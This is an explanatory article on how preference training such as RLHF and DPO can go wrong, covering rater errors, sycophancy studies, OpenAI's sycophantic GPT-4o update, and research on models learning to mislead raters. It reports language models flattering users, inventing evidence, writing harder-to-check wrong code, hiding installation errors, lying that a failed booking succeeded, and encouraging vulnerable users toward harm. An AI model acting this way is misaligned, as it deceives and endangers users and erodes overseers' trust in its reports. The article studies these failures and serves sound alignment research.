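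*OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent to do multi-step research, where each new attempt during reinforcement learning is expensive. It has the SFT model make several attempts at each task, then pairs each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest-scoring, giving up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. The data stays fixed during DPO, but it starts out on-policy because the SFT model made every attempt.

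### How much of the difference comes from the data?

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained two policies with the same loss, IPO, to separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. A large model supplied the "true" preferences for a fixed set of comparisons. The researchers trained one policy directly on these comparisons. For the other, they trained a smaller preference model on the same comparisons and used it to judge fresh pairs of responses from the policy, so neither policy had more information about the true preferences.

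Fresh responses gave better results at the same KL divergence on all four tasks: summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Their best result was also higher on every task, though by a smaller margin on harmlessness and chat.

One possible explanation is that the policy writes a wider range of responses than the fixed set contains. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from a run with fresh responses, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. The new policy did little better than the one trained on the original comparisons, except on chat. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduced the first run, as expected, and shuffling them slightly did no harm. The benefit came from training on each response at about the time the policy would have written it.

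The researchers also trained a new policy from the SFT model on pairs of responses from the final, successful policy. The new policy improved only slightly because these responses, though better, were too different from what it could already write. Pairs generated by the SFT model itself worked better, which supports *OffSeeker*'s approach.

The policy trained on fixed responses correctly predicted 60% to 70% of the preferences in the original dataset. The policy trained on fresh responses predicted fewer than half, but it wrote better responses. DPO on a fixed set mainly trains a policy to rank other models' responses, which is a different skill from writing good ones. The experiments used a simulated judge and small policies, mostly with 770 million parameters, though the gap remained with larger policies. Swamy and colleagues later found a similar advantage for fresh summaries with DPO's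 loss.

The algorithm matters too. Tajwar and colleagues found that it helps to lower the probability of bad responses and to train on responses newly sampled from the model, and that the two benefits add to each other. Both matter most when the reference model rarely produces the best responses. When it already produces them often, imitating good responses from a fixed set can be enough.

It is less clear whether PPO has any advantage once DPO also gets fresh responses. Xu and colleagues' version of DPO with refreshed responses solved 34.2% of the introductory programming problems, compared with 44.4% for PPO. But this version used correct solutions from the dataset whenever the model failed to write one, so its data was only partly fresh. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Jack Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta compared DPO with GRPO on mathematics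 and on following instructions. With fresh or regularly refreshed responses, the two performed similarly, and both did much better than DPO trained on a fixed set of responses. On these tasks, then, most of DPO's disadvantage came from its data rather than its loss.

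## What happens when raters judge wrongly?

PPO, DPO and best-of-*n* sampling all treat raters' choices as evidence of which response is better. If a rater picks the worse response, training uses that choice just as it would a correct one. The harm depends largely on whether raters make different mistakes or the same one.

### Random slips and shared mistakes

Suppose raters would prefer a correct explanation of the sky to a wrong one 90% of the time, but they also click the wrong button in one comparison out of five. The correct explanation then wins this share of comparisons:

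$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but the correct explanation still scores higher. Random rating errors narrow the gap between responses, but they can't reverse the order unless they affect more than half of all comparisons. Below that level, the reward model can still learn which response is better, given enough data.

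A shared mistake can reverse the order. Suppose the wrong explanation is fluent and confident, and raters miss its error 70% of the time. Those who miss it prefer the wrong explanation, and the others prefer the correct one. The reward model then learns this gap in favour of the wrong explanation:

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

Adding raters makes the estimate much more precise, but it is still an estimate of the wrong thing. With 100 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.45 to 1.32. With 10,000, it runs from 0.80 to 0.89.

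Asking several raters about each pair can make matters worse. If five raters judge independently and the developers record the majority's choice, the wrong explanation's share rises from 70% to 84% in the example with the missed error. The same procedure helps in the example with random slips, where the correct explanation's share rises from 74% to 89%.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies the mistake. With a β of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the wrong explanation by about 4,800 in the optimal policy. New comparisons from the raters would repeat the mistake, because the reward model already predicts their judgements accurately.

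### A preference for agreement

The best-studied shared mistake is favouring responses that agree with the user. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta:

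| What the user did | How the assistants responded |
|---|---|
| Said they liked or disliked a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution | They praised the text more if the user liked it and criticised it more if the user didn't |
| Questioned a correct answer | They often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Tentatively suggested a wrong answer | Their accuracy fell, by up to 27% for Llama 2 |
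| Credited a famous poem to the wrong poet | They often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked |

In one example, GPT-4 correctly said that China was the largest producer of rice in 2020. The user replied that this didn't seem right and asked if GPT-4 was sure. The model apologised and changed its answer to India.

These tests show that the assistants were sycophantic, but not why. To find out whether raters had encouraged it, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 qualities, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used these labels to predict the raters' choices. Its predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

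Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters chose. Truthful responses were also more likely to win. No single quality changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. But with a β of 0.1, even a rise from 50% to 56% makes the optimal policy's odds of giving that response 11 times higher.

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. This reward model had learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from AI ones. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, then compared the reward model's scores for different replies. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it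 scored lower 45% of the time.

Crowd workers showed a similar weakness. They usually preferred the fuller corrections to the sycophantic responses, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The comparison partly tested whether workers could recognise a falsehood without looking it up, since they did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves. The test was also severe, because the researchers had chosen each sycophantic response from 4,096 samples to be as convincing as possible.

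Optimising for the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user and to repeat the user's mistakes about poems. But when researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. They were still more sycophantic than the responses the reward model chose after it was given a conversation in which the user asked for the truth. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences can't be the only cause.

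In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training. Pretrained models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. Even versions that had been through only SFT did this, which suggests that the habit can begin before training on preferences. When the user's objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

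The same study found a second sycophantic behaviour with a different origin, so reducing one kind may leave another untouched. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Gotta Catch them all*, which studied three proposed types of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the model's responses identified the type 57.8% of the time, but the three types were perfectly separable in the model's internal representations from the fourteenth layer onwards.

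Sycophancy has no standard measure, so it is hard to tell whether models are improving. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main ways of measuring it in earlier research. They also point out that this research doesn't test whether people see the responses as sycophantic. A model that abandons a correct answer has clearly made an error, but whether warm praise for a poem counts as flattery depends partly on the reader.

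### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

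A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest response 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.8. If user ratings count for 30% of the total, the rewards are:

$$\text{honest: } 0.7 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.79 \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.52$$

The honest response scores higher until user ratings count for about 55% of the total, after which the flattering one does. Near that point, a modest change in the weights would change which response the policy learns to give. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or said how much each change contributed.

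OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users seemed to like the model in a trial. This was weak evidence that it was safe, because the trial relied partly on the same kind of user ratings that had probably encouraged the flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

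The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the problem quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributes the model's sycophancy to the company's focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, the company also said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if user trials went well.

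### When training makes errors harder to spot

A policy could also learn to make wrong answers look right. This would be harder to detect than flattery, which is often easy to notice once someone looks for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training, without any attempt to make a model deceptive.

The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and a full set of unit tests determined whether the program was correct. Both models had about 7 billion parameters and were trained with SFT, then PPO.

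For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest unit tests.

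They then asked people to judge responses from before and after PPO, without saying which were which. The 35 judges for the reading task were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and had three minutes per question. Ten students with experience in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run the code and write their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements. The table shows how often judges were wrong overall, and how often they approved a response when it was incorrect:

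| Task and reward | Change in approval | All judgements wrong, before → after | Incorrect responses approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the responses were barely more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward model, judges did worse than chance.

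The judges were at least as careful after PPO as before. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after PPO, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of judges made more mistakes after PPO, depending on the task and reward, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people.

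PPO had changed the responses themselves. Before it, the reading model's responses sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One judge agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. One such program passed all the tests the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests. An earlier program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full tests but failed the judge's first test.

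The researchers also ran PPO with the true answers as the reward. The models then gave more correct responses, and their incorrect ones misled people far less often. So the problem came from imperfect rewards, not from PPO itself. However, the experiment does not show how much of the imperfection came from people's mistakes and how much from the reward models' own errors. The problem occurred even though the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit.

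The study also covers only small models and two kinds of task. In normal use, people might spend more than ten minutes checking an important program, or much less than three minutes checking a chatbot's answer.

Developers can't assume they would notice misleading responses, because they could be fooled in the same way as raters. An automatic detector, a classifier trained on a model's internal representations, did little better than guessing when it looked for errors in programs from the model trained with PPO. The same technique had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly.

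### Raters who see only part of the work

Wen's judges could read the whole response, even if they didn't have time to check everything. But often a rater can't see everything a model did. For example, an agent that installs software might run hundreds of commands and report only the result.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In one example, an agent is asked to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that hides error messages. The rater sees only a log, so if the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

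To put numbers on the example, suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, skipping CUDA is worth 0, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −6, because it takes longer to find and repair. A trusting rater thinks there is only a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure, so a silent log seems to be worth 0.2 × −6 = −1.2:

| What the agent does | Value as the rater sees it | True value |
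|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | −1.2 | 0 |
| Installs it and shows errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × −4 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × −1.2 = 2.4 | 0 |

In this example, RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, although showing them is better for the user. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means raising the apparent value of the work by making raters overestimate it. Showing errors would look better to a rater only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above two thirds.

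Greater suspicion doesn't always help. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious rater assumes the agent skipped the job. The agent then learns to produce a long log proving it did the work, even though the rater would prefer not to read one. This is overjustification, or spending too much effort on making good work visible.

The paper proves that if raters' limited view leads RLHF to favour a policy that is worse than the best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model given what they believe happened, and logs that are fully determined by what happened. The result also applies to DPO, because the misleading information is already in the comparisons.

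Raters are more likely to see only part of the work when a task is long, because checking every step takes too much time. If an agent takes 400 steps and a rater reads 20 chosen at random, the rater has only a 5% chance of seeing the one command that hid an error. Long tasks can also involve more evidence that the rater has no access to. When a chatbot searches the web, for instance, the user may see its answer but not the pages it read.

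One remedy is to fit the reward model in a way that accounts for what the rater could see. This produced the best policy in three of four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The method requires knowing what raters believe when they see each log, which would be very hard to establish for real tasks. Even with that knowledge, comparisons sometimes can't reveal what the rater wants. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so no comparison can distinguish the two cases.

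### Training on users' ratings

Hired raters usually judge other people's conversations, but users rate their own, so the conversation gives the policy information about its rater. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a policy might learn from this by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

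In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from travelling. In another setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and gave good ratings when the model encouraged it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging these users to give in.

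Most real users wouldn't reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. These users' conversations contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving the other 98% suitable advice. Sensible ratings from a large majority don't prevent this if the policy can tell the groups apart, because it can learn a different response for each.

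Standard tests missed most of this. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data, even as much as 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with GPT-4o mini worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

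The researchers did not test real users, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic. The experiments show what this kind of training can produce but don't measure how often it happens in products. Hired raters offer some protection because a policy usually has no information about which rater will judge it, but it can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

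### Helping raters find mistakes

One response to these problems is to give raters an AI critic that points out possible errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train such critics at OpenAI. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human-written ones in 63% of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. Most of that data didn't involve code, so some of the critics' skill carried over to other tasks.

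A critic can help a lot without finding every error. In the example of the confident but wrong explanation, raters missed the error 70% of the time. If a critic reduced that rate to 40%, the wrong explanation would win 40% of comparisons, and the gap would change from 0.85 in its favour to 0.41 against it.

But critics can also invent errors. Suppose the critic raises a false objection to the *correct* explanation, which persuades 15% of the raters who would otherwise have chosen it. The wrong explanation's share then rises to:

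$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.49$$

The correct explanation still wins, but its lead falls from 60–40 to 51–49. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone, while reporting fewer imaginary ones. These results are about finding errors, so we can't infer from them how much better a policy trained on the corrected judgements would be. Wen and colleagues add that most research on helping raters has not tested the kind of subtle, misleading errors their models produced.

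Developers can also pay for more time or expertise, which should help when raters could find an error but are too rushed to look for it. But this is expensive. Wen and colleagues paid up to $9 for each correct judgement of a program, and at that rate 100,000 judgements would cost $900,000. Lang and colleagues point to research on combining a few expensive judgements from people who can see everything with many cheap ones from people who can't.

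A developer with a limited budget might send only the doubtful cases to experts. In the reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on users' replies, larger gaps between two responses' scores went with higher accuracy, so a small gap could identify the pairs to send. This works well for noise but may miss bias. If most raters share a mistake, the reward model will learn to score the worse response much higher, and the large gap will keep the pair from being sent to an expert.

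A different approach is to judge a response by its consequences. A rater may be impressed by an installation log without errors, but the user will find out that the installation failed when a program doesn't start. Waiting for real outcomes would slow training down, so *RLHS* (2025) shows evaluators the simulated consequences of a response before they judge it. In simulations of three consulting tasks and in experiments with people, this method produced significantly more useful advice than training on immediate impressions, and users remained highly satisfied.

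However, the simulation has to predict the consequences correctly. If it wrongly predicts that a program will run, the rater is no better informed than before. The paper also warns that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes in which one event affects many later ones. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction follows similar reasoning but relies on real users, who may not discover a false claim for months, if at all.

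### Can better feedback solve the problem?

Researchers disagree about how far such improvements can go. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which developers could solve within the method, and fundamental ones, which need methods beyond it. If a rater misses an obvious error because of a tight deadline, the problem looks tractable, but if the rater couldn't find the error even with unlimited time, the problem is more fundamental, because RLHF relies on people recognising good responses.

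The problem is arguably fundamental, because training reinforces whatever earns a high reward, including exploiting weaknesses in the people or models that supply it. Better feedback removes some of these weaknesses, but training still rewards the model for exploiting others. In the booking experiment, for example, the model switched to discouraging travel once the filter caught its lies. Williams and colleagues argue that any source of feedback will be somewhat imperfect. As models take on harder tasks, people will also be able to check less of their work unaided.

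RLHF does not inevitably teach a model to mislead. The best evidence is Wen's experiment with the true answers as the reward, in which the same training method improved correctness and the model misled people much less. When developers know what the bias is, even a few hundred corrections can have a large effect. They did when Peng and colleagues relabelled complaints about refusals, though the model did somewhat worse on ordinary requests. Sharma's results also support improving the feedback, since people usually recognised the truth when a response explained it well.

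Both sides can accept these results, because researchers had the true answers only for tasks they could already check. It is still unclear whether critics and other aids can improve people's judgement as fast as models learn to get around it during training. Developers could test this by repeating Wen's experiment with raters who have a critic's help. If people still approved more incorrect responses after training than before, the critic would not have solved the problem, even if it had caught many errors.
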